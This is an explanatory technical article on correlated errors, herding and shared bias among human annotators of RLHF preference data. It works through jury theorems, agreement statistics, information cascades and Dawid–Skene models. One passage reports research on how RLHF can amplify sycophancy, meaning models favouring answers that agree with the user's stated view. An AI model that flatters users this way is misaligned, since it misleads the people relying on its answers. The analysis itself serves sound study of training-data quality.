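# Annotator independence and herding in human preference data for model training

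## How preference labels are collected and what independence means

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. An annotator, or rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two answers and the mark form a preference pair. The developer uses thousands of these pairs to fit a second model, called a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

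Annotators make mistakes, and the usual defence is to collect many labels. When annotators err independently, their mistakes fall on different pairs and in different directions, so they largely cancel over a large dataset. A shared error is one that several annotators make for the same reason, and adding more annotators of the same kind only repeats it. Herding occurs when annotators see others' judgments and follow them.

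Nobody knows how far preference data annotators depart from independence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that no study has directly measured the correlation between RLHF annotators. The available evidence is indirect, and interpreting it requires some knowledge of how labels are produced.

### From prompt to reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The labels covered answers to prompts like "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", a made-up example that OpenAI modelled on real customer requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them partly by a screening test on sensitive prompts and partly by how often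 they agreed with its own researchers on a labeling task. The contractors received training and detailed written instructions, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. An annotator then ranked between four and nine answers to one prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs.

Other developers show annotators two answers at a time. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an early Anthropic interface in which the annotator chats with the model and chooses between two replies. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while early Anthropic work used eight points and no tie. Training usually keeps only the direction of the choice, so a slight preference and a strong one become the same label. Lambert adds that researchers have not thoroughly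 studied how small interface changes affect annotators.

The written guidelines matter at least as much as the screen. The data buyer and the annotation vendor agree on long documents full of corner cases and priorities. Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that outsiders normally never see these documents. OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions were an early exception. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), the researchers gave Scale AI instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. Data typically arrives in weekly batches, and the first weeks of a contract go to calibration.

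Reviewers also check some labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says the industry relies mainly on expert checks for quality control, but argues that they work poorly for preferences. An expert who disagrees with an annotator may have caught a careless label or just have different taste. Liu and colleagues prefer to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves. Review can also weaken independence. A reviewer who sees the annotator's choice first may be swayed by it, and annotators who learn what a particular reviewer accepts may start to repeat that reviewer's mistakes.

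### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂. It depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

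Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices. That sum is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, and the product equals the joint probability of all the choices only if the choices are independent. Training therefore treats each label as an independent draw whose probability depends only on the pair's two scores. The formula has no term for the annotator's identity, the version of the guidelines or whatever else was on the screen.

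Liu and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. The probability on the left is the share of a population that would prefer y₁, and each label is the choice of one person drawn at random from that population. They say that mainstream reward modeling relies on this assumption, often without researchers noticing.

OpenAI ran into one violation early on. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were "very correlated within each labeling task". When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The fix deals with pairs that come from one annotator and share answers. It leaves untouched two annotators who lean the same way on different prompts. (A separate debate, over the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", concerns correlated utilities across answers,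 which Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, try to estimate, and is a different matter from correlated annotators.)

### Conditional independence

Complete independence between annotators would be a bad sign. Two competent annotators should agree more often than chance, because both respond to the same difference in quality. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, make this point with jurors. A competent juror's opinion that the defendant is guilty is evidence of guilt, so it also makes it more likely that another competent juror thinks the same.

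The useful condition is therefore conditional independence. Hold fixed the latent truth, meaning the unobserved answer that the labels should reveal, and ask whether one annotator's label still tells you anything about another's. For annotators A and B and latent truth T, conditional independence means:

P(A, B | T) = P(A | T) × P(B | T)

The meaning of "latent truth" depends on the task. If one answer contains an arithmetic error, there is a correct verdict. If annotators are choosing between two poems, the best available target is the preference of some defined population, and an "error" is a departure from what that population would choose. Ziegler and colleagues noted that their queries had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and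 doubt that annotators always have a preference to report. They argue that disagreement is mostly random error only if annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views.

In a simple example, five annotators judge pairs in which one answer is better, and each annotator is right 70% of the time. When they judge alone, any two of them are both right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The interface then starts showing all five the same AI suggestion, which is also right 70% of the time. On each pair, each annotator follows the suggestion with probability one half and otherwise judges alone.

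Each annotator is still right on 70% of pairs, but is now right with probability 85% when the suggestion is right and only 35% when it is wrong. Averaged over both cases, two annotators are both right on about 54% of pairs and both wrong on about 14%. If A gets a pair wrong, the chance that B does too is now 47.5%, up from 30%, so their labels are no longer conditionally independent given the better answer.

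The two annotators also agree more often, on 68.5% of pairs instead of 58%. A developer wants agreement that comes from the truth, but half of this extra agreement is on the wrong answer.

### Three sources of dependence

The AI suggestion in the example is a common cause, a single factor that affects several annotators at once, even if they have no contact with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters can be statistically dependent even when they do not affect one another. Shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot room can push their votes the same way. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunny weather that makes every juror more lenient. Even when the defendant is innocent, one juror's "innocent" vote is evidence that the sun is out, and therefore that the next juror is more likely to vote the same way.

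The interface, the guidelines and any suggestion on the screen are common causes that can push annotators' labels in the same direction. InstructGPT hedged too much, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this came partly from their own instruction to reward "epistemic humility". Every annotator who followed that instruction would have leaned toward cautious answers. OpenAI's hiring rule may be another common cause, since people selected for agreement with the same researchers probably share some of those researchers' blind spots. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose sustained strain at work, because a few vendors employ large teams on similar schedules and material. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and the effect on preference labels is still a hypothesis. *JABER* (2026), which presents a method for checking labels,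 lists common causes for AI raters, which may share model families, training data and prompts.

Herding comes from direct influence, in which one annotator sees another's label, score or comment and moves toward it. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that in the extreme case, where a crowd blindly copies one leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. OpenAI's chat room could have introduced a common cause, if everybody read the same answer from a researcher, or direct influence, if annotators followed a colleague's posted verdict.

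Once an analyst accounts for every common cause, the remaining errors are independent again. In the worked example, a record of the suggestion for each pair would be enough. Among pairs with a right suggestion, two annotators are both right 0.85 × 0.85 of the time, as independence requires. Recording background conditions does not correct for direct influence, because the information passes from one annotator to the next. The analyst would have to know who saw whose label, and in what order.

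Some items are also hard for everyone. Suppose that annotators get 90% of the easy pairs right, and that the other half of the pairs are toss-ups. Average accuracy is still 70%. Two annotators who work separately and see no suggestion will still both be wrong on 13% of pairs, compared with 9% under conditional independence. Misleading pairs are worse than toss-ups because each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, a fluent answer with an invented fact may fool most readers.

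Strictly speaking, a hard item is also a common cause. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors are not independent given the truth, because they all learn about it through the same body of evidence. Annotators who compare the same two answers also share a body of evidence. Separating hard items from other common causes is still useful because the remedies differ. A developer can remove a suggestion or rewrite a guideline, but a pair that annotators cannot judge from the text stays hard under any interface and may need an expert or a fact check.

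### Why most pairs carry one label

Each of these patterns would be easier to spot if several people labeled every pair, but usually only one does. Ouyang and colleagues say that a single contractor labeled most of their comparisons "for cost reasons". The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) imitate typical RLHF data by keeping one randomly chosen annotation of the four that the MultiPref dataset has for each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per item, so it could not use many open datasets in which each annotator rates a different subset. HelpSteer2 is an exception, with three to five annotators for each of its 12,000 pairs, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

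There is also a statistical case for single labels. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) studied how to spend a fixed labeling budget when unlabeled examples are free, so that a second label on an old example costs as much as a first label on a new one. They proved that, once workers are good enough, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times. Image classification experiments, some with simulated workers and some with real crowd labels, supported this.

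Khetan and colleagues' result assumes the Dawid–Skene model, in which each worker has fixed error rates and workers err independently given the true label. With one label per example, the standard way of fitting that model rates every worker as perfect, because no labels conflict. They therefore train a classifier on all the labels and score each worker against its predictions. This works well for finding a careless individual, but if all the workers share an error, the classifier can learn it, and the workers who make it will look accurate.

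With a single label per pair, shared error can't be seen within the pair, but it remains in the dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for its effect. If a fraction f of labels comes from annotators working under some condition, and that condition changes the probability of preferring one kind of answer by δ, the average preference in the data shifts by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points, and collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce it. The shift persists even if the affected annotators are statistically independent of one another, because they still lean the same way. Correlation between annotators is a separate problem because it makes the data equivalent to a smaller number of independent labels.

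*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a bias toward answers that endorse the view expressed in the prompt. When the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as in Anthropic's chat interface, each annotator may favor their own opinion. Two annotators with opposite politics would then favor opposite sides of an issue, and a count of left-leaning and right-leaning labels might look balanced. But both annotators' labels would favor answers that agree with the user, so that bias would remain across the dataset. The paper conjectures that having someone other than the prompt's author label the answers weakens this bias.

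### What agreement statistics measure

Where pairs do carry several labels, developers usually report inter-rater agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the common measures. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales. James treats the two measures as equivalent when there are two annotators, the labels are unordered and none are missing.

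In both formulas, chance means random matching of labels. Neither formula includes the latent truth, so neither can separate accuracy from shared error. In every row of the table, two annotators are each right 70% of the time. The better answer appears equally often on the left and right, so chance agreement is 50%. The last column gives the accuracy an analyst would infer from the agreement rate by assuming conditional independence and equal skill.

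| How the two annotators work | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa | Inferred accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, all pairs equally hard | 49% | 9% | 58% | 0.16 | 70% |
| Alone, half the pairs easy and half toss-ups | 53% | 13% | 66% | 0.32 | 78% |
| Each follows a common suggestion half the time | 54.25% | 14.25% | 68.5% | 0.37 | 80% |
| One copies the other half the time | 59.5% | 19.5% | 79% | 0.58 | 88% |

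Kappa more than triples from the top row to the bottom, while the annotators' accuracy stays the same. A manager who chose a labeling process by its kappa would choose the one with copying.

Guidelines can have a similar effect even when annotators don't copy each other. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. A guideline that defines "helpful" as "informative" will raise agreement, but whether it also raises accuracy depends on what the intended users mean by "helpful". In ordinary annotation work, a manager can mix in test items with known answers to check whether annotators who agree are also correct. Liu and colleagues stress that preference tasks typically have no true label to test against.

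## Theory: what correlated errors do to a majority verdict

The usual argument for asking several raters instead of one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of raters choose between two answers, one of which is better. It also assumes that each rater is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the raters err independently. Under these assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

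Adding raters quickly makes the majority more accurate. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three raters, 83.7% with five, and 97.4% with 21. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other way of combining such votes makes fewer mistakes when either answer is equally likely to be the better one.

### Where the proof uses independence

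To see why larger groups do better, add two raters to a group of 2m + 1. The new votes change the outcome only if the old majority had a margin of one. A wrong majority of one becomes right if both newcomers are right, and a right majority of one becomes wrong if both newcomers are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the net gain:

C(2m+1, m) × p^(m+1) × (1 − p)^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

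Here C(2m+1, m) is the number of ways to pick m raters out of 2m + 1. The gain is positive whenever p is above one half. At 70% accuracy, going from three raters to five adds 3 × 0.7² × 0.3² × 0.4, or 5.3 percentage points, which raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%.

The formula multiplies the raters' individual probabilities together, which is valid only if the raters are independent. If they share errors, an additional rater is more likely to be wrong on a pair that the others got wrong, and so is less likely to correct the majority verdict.

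The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. As more raters are added, the share who are right on a given pair therefore approaches 70%, which is above half. If the raters' errors have a common cause, the share can approach different values on different pairs, and some of those values may be below half.

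### The effective number of raters

A short calculation shows how much information correlated raters provide. Score each judgment 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' scores, so that their covariance is ρσ². The average of n scores then has variance:

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The n raters contribute their own variances, and the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of raters contribute their covariances. With independent raters the variance is simply σ²/n. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance as the correlated group's:

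n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, no group is worth more than four independent raters. Small correlations also matter when the group is large. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 labels are worth 99 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for numerical estimates and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine AI raters and found that it provided two effective votes.

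The ceiling depends on the correlation staying the same as the group grows. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews a 2017 result by Pivato showing that large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small. Correlations that are mainly local can meet this condition. Suppose 100 raters work in 20 teams of five, raters within a team have a correlation of 0.25, and different teams err independently. Each team is equivalent to 2.5 independent raters, so all 100 are equivalent to 50. If the same correlation held between all 100 raters, they would be equivalent to only 3.9.

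### Five raters and a shared suggestion

In the earlier example, five raters, each right 70% of the time, follow an equally accurate common suggestion with probability one half. This is a version of the "opinion leader" model that Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) introduced in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) proves that the correlation in this model equals the square of the probability of following if the source is exactly as accurate as the raters. The probability is squared because two raters share the source's errors only when both follow it, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The five raters are therefore worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5 independent ones.

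The majority's accuracy takes two steps to work out:

- When the suggestion is right, each rater is right with probability 85%, and the majority of five is right 97.3% of the time.
- When the suggestion is wrong, each rater is right with probability 35%, and the majority is right only 23.5% of the time.

The suggestion is right on 70% of pairs, so the majority is right 0.7 × 97.3% + 0.3 × 23.5% = 75.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% without the suggestion. Wrong verdicts rise by about half, from 16.3% of pairs to 24.8%, although no rater has become less accurate. Meanwhile, pairwise agreement rises from 58% to 68.5%.

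The majority verdict is most accurate with five raters. Seven do slightly worse, and the majority of 21 raters is right only 72.3% of the time. In a very large group, almost exactly 85% of the raters are right when the suggestion is right and 35% when it is wrong. The majority therefore agrees with the suggestion on practically every pair, and its accuracy falls to 70%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between independence and competence that explains this result. Holding the suggestion fixed makes the raters independent again, but they are then worse than a coin toss on 30% of pairs. A more realistic jury theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, allows for such misleading circumstances. Under this theorem, larger groups do better if accuracy exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The example does not meet this condition,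 because the raters' accuracy is 15 points below one half on 30% of pairs and never 15 points above it.

The majority's accuracy depends heavily on how often raters follow the suggestion. If each follows it with probability π, a rater is right with probability 0.7 × (1 − π) when the suggestion is wrong. This stays above one half if π is below 2/7, or about 29%. Enough raters then judge for themselves to outvote a wrong suggestion, so a very large group is almost always right. Karge's general condition gives the same threshold, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. A small group still loses some accuracy below this threshold. If five raters each follow the suggestion one time in five, their majority is right 81.8% of the time.

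### Why the correlation alone is not enough

The effective number describes the variance of an average but does not determine how often a majority is right. Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski (2010) with showing that groups with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

Suppose instead that the interface shows the suggestion on only a quarter of pairs, chosen at random, and that every rater accepts it. The raters judge all other pairs alone. Each rater is still right 70% of the time. Any two are still both right on 54.25% of pairs and both wrong on 14.25%, so their agreement and correlation are unchanged.

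| Raters | Effective number with a suggestion | Majority right: no suggestion | Majority right: each rater follows half the time | Majority right: all follow on a quarter of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 78.4% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 83.7% | 75.2% | 80.3% |
| 9 | 3 | 90.1% | 74.8% | 85.1% |
| 21 | 3.5 | 97.4% | 72.3% | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100% | 70.0% | 92.5% |

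In the last column, the shared errors affect only a quarter of the pairs, and additional raters still help on the rest. In the column before it, the suggestion affects every pair. A developer who knew only how often two raters agreed could not tell these situations apart. Knowing how often all five agreed would help, because they are unanimous on 37.8% of pairs when everyone accepts the suggestion on a quarter of them, and on 34.7% when each rater follows it half the time.

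The limit also depends on the form of the shared influence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this influence as a continuous quantity that can push all voters slightly or strongly. Even with unlimited voters, a majority vote then removes only some of a single voter's error.

### Information cascades

So far the raters have shared a source without seeing one another's labels. When people judge in sequence and can see earlier choices, they may herd for rational reasons. Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published models of this in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory and defines an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence.

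Their basic model fits a labeling process with reviews. Suppose Ann labels a pair of answers, Bob reviews her label, and Carol audits both. Each reads the answers and forms a private impression, which is right 70% of the time. Each wants to be right and sees the earlier choices, but not the impressions behind them.

1. Ann has only her own impression to go on. She chooses answer A.
2. Bob can infer that Ann's impression favored A. If his own impression also favors A, he agrees. If it favors B, the two impressions cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
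3. Carol sees two votes for A, but her own impression favors B. Ann's vote tells her Ann's impression. Bob's vote is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin.

If A is the better answer, Ann chooses it with probability 0.7. Bob then chooses it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the chance that both vote for A is 59.5%. If B is better, the chance that both vote for A is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5%. Before considering her own impression, Carol should therefore put the probability that A is better at 59.5 / (59.5 + 19.5) = 75.3%. Her own impression that B is better lowers this to 56.7%, which is still above half, so she chooses A.

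Carol would have chosen A whatever her impression was, so her vote gives the next rater no new information. The fourth rater is therefore in the same position as Carol and also chooses A, as does every rater after that. A hundred votes for A then provide no more evidence than the first two.

The cascade settles on the worse answer about a quarter of the time. The first two raters both choose the better answer with probability 59.5% and both choose the worse one with probability 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases they split, their votes cancel, and the next two raters face the same odds. The eventual cascade is therefore right with probability 59.5 / 79 = 75.3%. If the hundred raters had voted without seeing one another's choices, their majority would have been right almost every time.

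The majority of five raters is right 75.1% of the time when they work in sequence and 83.7% of the time when they work separately. Working in sequence does not make any individual less accurate. Ann and Bob are still each right 70% of the time, the next two raters 74.2% and the fifth 75.1%. The later raters gain by using earlier choices, but this hides evidence that the group could have used. In a laboratory experiment, Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, also found that individuals became more accurate while majorities became less accurate.

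The result depends on what raters can see and how they respond. If they could see each other's private evidence, it would accumulate, and later raters would almost always be right. Stubbornness also helps. If raters trust their own impression instead of tossing a coin when their evidence cancels out, Bob's vote always reveals what he thought, and the chance of a correct cascade rises from 75.3% to 84.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly argue that overconfidence can benefit a group because overconfident people reveal more of their own evidence.

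Cascades do not form if even a slight change in a person's evidence slightly changes their answer, as it might on a continuous scale. But adding just one option can make answers less informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who are right 70% of the time and whose loss is proportional to the squared distance between their answer and the truth. Given a middle option, the first person takes it regardless of the evidence, because the penalty for a confident mistake is too large. The next person learns nothing from that choice. A "tie" button could have the same effect if annotators feared being badly wrong, although they need not herd if the interface hides earlier labels.

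Cascades are also fragile. Suppose that, after a hundred votes for A, everyone sees one new piece of evidence for B that is right 70% of the time. The probability that A is better falls from 75.3% to 56.7%, and the next rater whose impression favors B will vote for B. A single piece of public evidence can undo a long run of agreement, which would not happen if the hundred votes were independent.

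### When following a source helps

The suggestion in the worked example was no more accurate than the raters, so it could only make their errors more alike, but sources are often better informed. *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) examines how opinion leaders influence majorities and, according to Karge, allows the leader's accuracy to differ from the voters'.

Suppose that the suggestion is right 90% of the time and that each rater still follows it with probability one half. Individual accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The majority of five is right 0.9 × 97.3% + 0.1 × 23.5% = 90.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% without a suggestion. By Karge's formula for a source whose accuracy differs from the raters', the correlation is 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the earlier suggestion. The raters copy just as often, but they share fewer errors because the suggestion is wrong less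 often. Pairwise agreement is 72.5%. Both suggestions raise agreement, but the earlier one makes the majority less accurate and this one makes it more accurate.

The benefit depends on group size. The last column below shows how accurate a suggestion must be to improve the majority verdict if raters follow it half the time.

| Raters | Majority right: no suggestion | Majority right: 90% suggestion | Accuracy the suggestion needs |
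|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

A suggestion helps an individual rater if it is more accurate than that rater, but it helps a majority only if it is nearly as accurate as the majority would have been without it. A suggestion with accuracy between these two levels makes every rater more accurate and the majority verdict less accurate. For example, a suggestion that is right 80% of the time raises each of five raters to 75% but lowers their majority from 83.7% to 82.6%.

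Most preference pairs have only one label, so the row for a single rater is often the relevant one. In that case, a suggestion that is more accurate than the annotator makes labels more accurate on average. It may still do harm if its errors fall mainly on one kind of pair, such as those with long answers, because a reward model can learn those errors.

When people rate in sequence, a slightly better-informed first rater can make the group less accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a rater a "fashion leader". If everyone knows that Ann is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, Bob always defers to her, and so does everyone after him. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75.3% in an ordinary cascade. Ann would have to be right more than 75.3% of the time for her reputation to help in the long run. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient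 Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

Influence does not have to create dependence. Estlund (1994) argued in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that deferring to opinion leaders can, under certain conditions, make voters more competent without violating independence. An easy way to do this is to give each rater a different source. If each of the five raters had a separate suggestion that was right 90% of the time, and the suggestions erred independently, each rater would again be right 80% of the time. Their majority would be right 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.0% when they share one suggestion.

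Independent sources of that quality may be hard to find, particularly if the suggestions come from similar AI models. A developer with only one good source can hide its suggestions from the raters and add them to the count afterwards. If the five raters judge alone and a suggestion that is right 90% of the time counts as two extra votes, the combined verdict is right 92.5% of the time. If the raters see the same suggestion and only their votes count, the figure is 90.0%, because those who follow the suggestion no longer report their own judgments.

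## Models that infer the true answer from many raters

A majority vote gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. In their example, anaesthetists used a standard form to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery.

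These models give more weight to labels from raters who usually agree with the others, on the assumption that those raters are probably accurate. This works if raters agree because they are right, but it can fail badly if they agree for some other reason.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The model has two kinds of parameters. The class frequency πₖ is the share of items whose latent true class is k. For preference pairs, the two classes are "left answer better" and "right answer better". Each rater j also has a confusion matrix, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the rater gives label l when the true class is k. With two classes, each rater has two free parameters, which are the rater's accuracy when the left answer is better and when the right answer is better. A rater who favors whatever appears on the left has high accuracy when the left answer is better and low accuracy when the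 right answer is better.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the probability of all the labels in a form equivalent to this, where yᵢⱼ is rater j's label for item i:

P(labels) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The innermost product multiplies the probabilities of the raters' labels for one item, given one possible true answer. This step is valid only if the labels are conditionally independent given that answer. The sum runs over the possible true answers, and the outer product runs over the items.

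An analyst who knew the true answers could estimate the confusion matrices by counting errors, and one who knew the confusion matrices could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. In the table below, three raters label six pairs, and the first guess is the share of votes for the left answer.

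| Pair | Dina | Eli | Faye | First guess: left better | After one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | 100% | 98.8% |
| 2 | left | left | left | 100% | 98.8% |
| 3 | left | left | right | 67% | 95.3% |
| 4 | right | right | right | 0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | right | right | left | 33% | 9.5% |
| 6 | right | right | left | 33% | 9.5% |

1. The maximization step treats the guesses as fractional counts. Pair 3 counts as two thirds of a "left" pair and one third of a "right" pair. The six pairs then contain 3⅓ left pairs and 2⅔ right pairs, so the frequency of "left" is 55.6%. Dina chose left on pairs 1 to 3, which contain 2⅔ of the 3⅓ left pairs, so her accuracy on left pairs is 80%. The same calculation gives her 87.5% on right pairs. Eli's figures are identical. Faye has 80% on left pairs but only 50% on right pairs.
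2. The expectation step applies Bayes' rule to each pair. For pair 5, the left answer has weight 0.556 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.018, and the right answer has weight 0.444 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.170. The probability that the left answer is better is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.170), or 9.5%.

Further iterations push Dina's and Eli's estimated accuracy to 100%. Faye's estimated chance of choosing left becomes two-thirds whichever answer is better, so her labels no longer affect the result. Six pairs are far too few to justify such confidence. A deeper problem is that the table would look the same if Eli had copied every label from Dina.

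Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Their software avoids this by adding a weak prior, equivalent to about eight earlier ratings at 60% accuracy. Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that full confusion matrices often overfit small datasets. A common simplification, the "one-coin" model, gives each rater a single accuracy for all classes. The likelihood can also have several peaks, and EM may stop at a lower one, so its result can depend on the starting guess.

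The Dawid–Skene model often beats majority voting on ordinary crowd labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on three datasets with reference answers and crowd labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. With EM, the model cut the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% on 19,033 items from the Text Retrieval Conference, from 21.3% to 12.0% on the 108-item Bluebird dataset, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on 800 textual entailment items.

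### What the model assumes

The model makes five main assumptions, and preference labeling puts pressure on all of them:

- Each item has one true answer. This is doubtful for matters of taste.
- Raters are stable. Their error rates do not change with practice, fatigue or a new version of the guidelines.
- All items in a class are equally difficult. A rater who is right 70% of the time has that accuracy on obvious pairs and close calls alike.
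- Raters err independently once the truth is fixed.
- Raters are better than chance on average. Otherwise the analyst cannot tell which of the two inferred classes is "left better".

Some variants relax the third assumption. GLAD, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe, gives each rater an ability and each item a difficulty. As items get harder, every competent rater's accuracy falls toward 50%, which accounts for the dependence that toss-up pairs create. But GLAD cannot represent a misleading pair, on which competent raters do worse than chance, so if most raters choose the worse answer, the model treats it as the better one.

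### When agreement reveals accuracy

Raters' error rates can be estimated without an answer key. Statisticians call parameters identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the exact frequencies of the observed data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, point out that identifiability concerns what an analyst could recover in principle, if there were no sampling error.

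Labels from two raters are not enough to determine how accurate each rater is and how common each class is. With two classes, there are five unknowns (one class frequency and two accuracies per rater), but the frequencies of the four possible label patterns give only three independent numbers. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. Having as many numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, and Allman and colleagues cite a model with 14 parameters and 15 available numbers that still does not have one. But if the three raters are conditionally independent, a theorem by Kruskal shows that the solution is unique in all but exceptional cases, although it does not show which class is which.

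A simple case shows how this works. Let the classes be balanced and give each rater one accuracy p. Define the rater's skill as a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If A₁₂ is the share of pairs on which raters 1 and 2 agree, conditional independence implies:

2A₁₂ − 1 = a₁ × a₂

Call the left side c₁₂. Three raters supply three such equations, which together give:

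a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If every two raters agree on 58% of pairs, each c is 0.16, so each skill is 0.4 and each accuracy is 70%. The equations have a second solution, in which every rater is right 30% of the time and every inferred answer is reversed. Ruling it out requires assuming that raters do better than chance, or knowing something about a particular rater.

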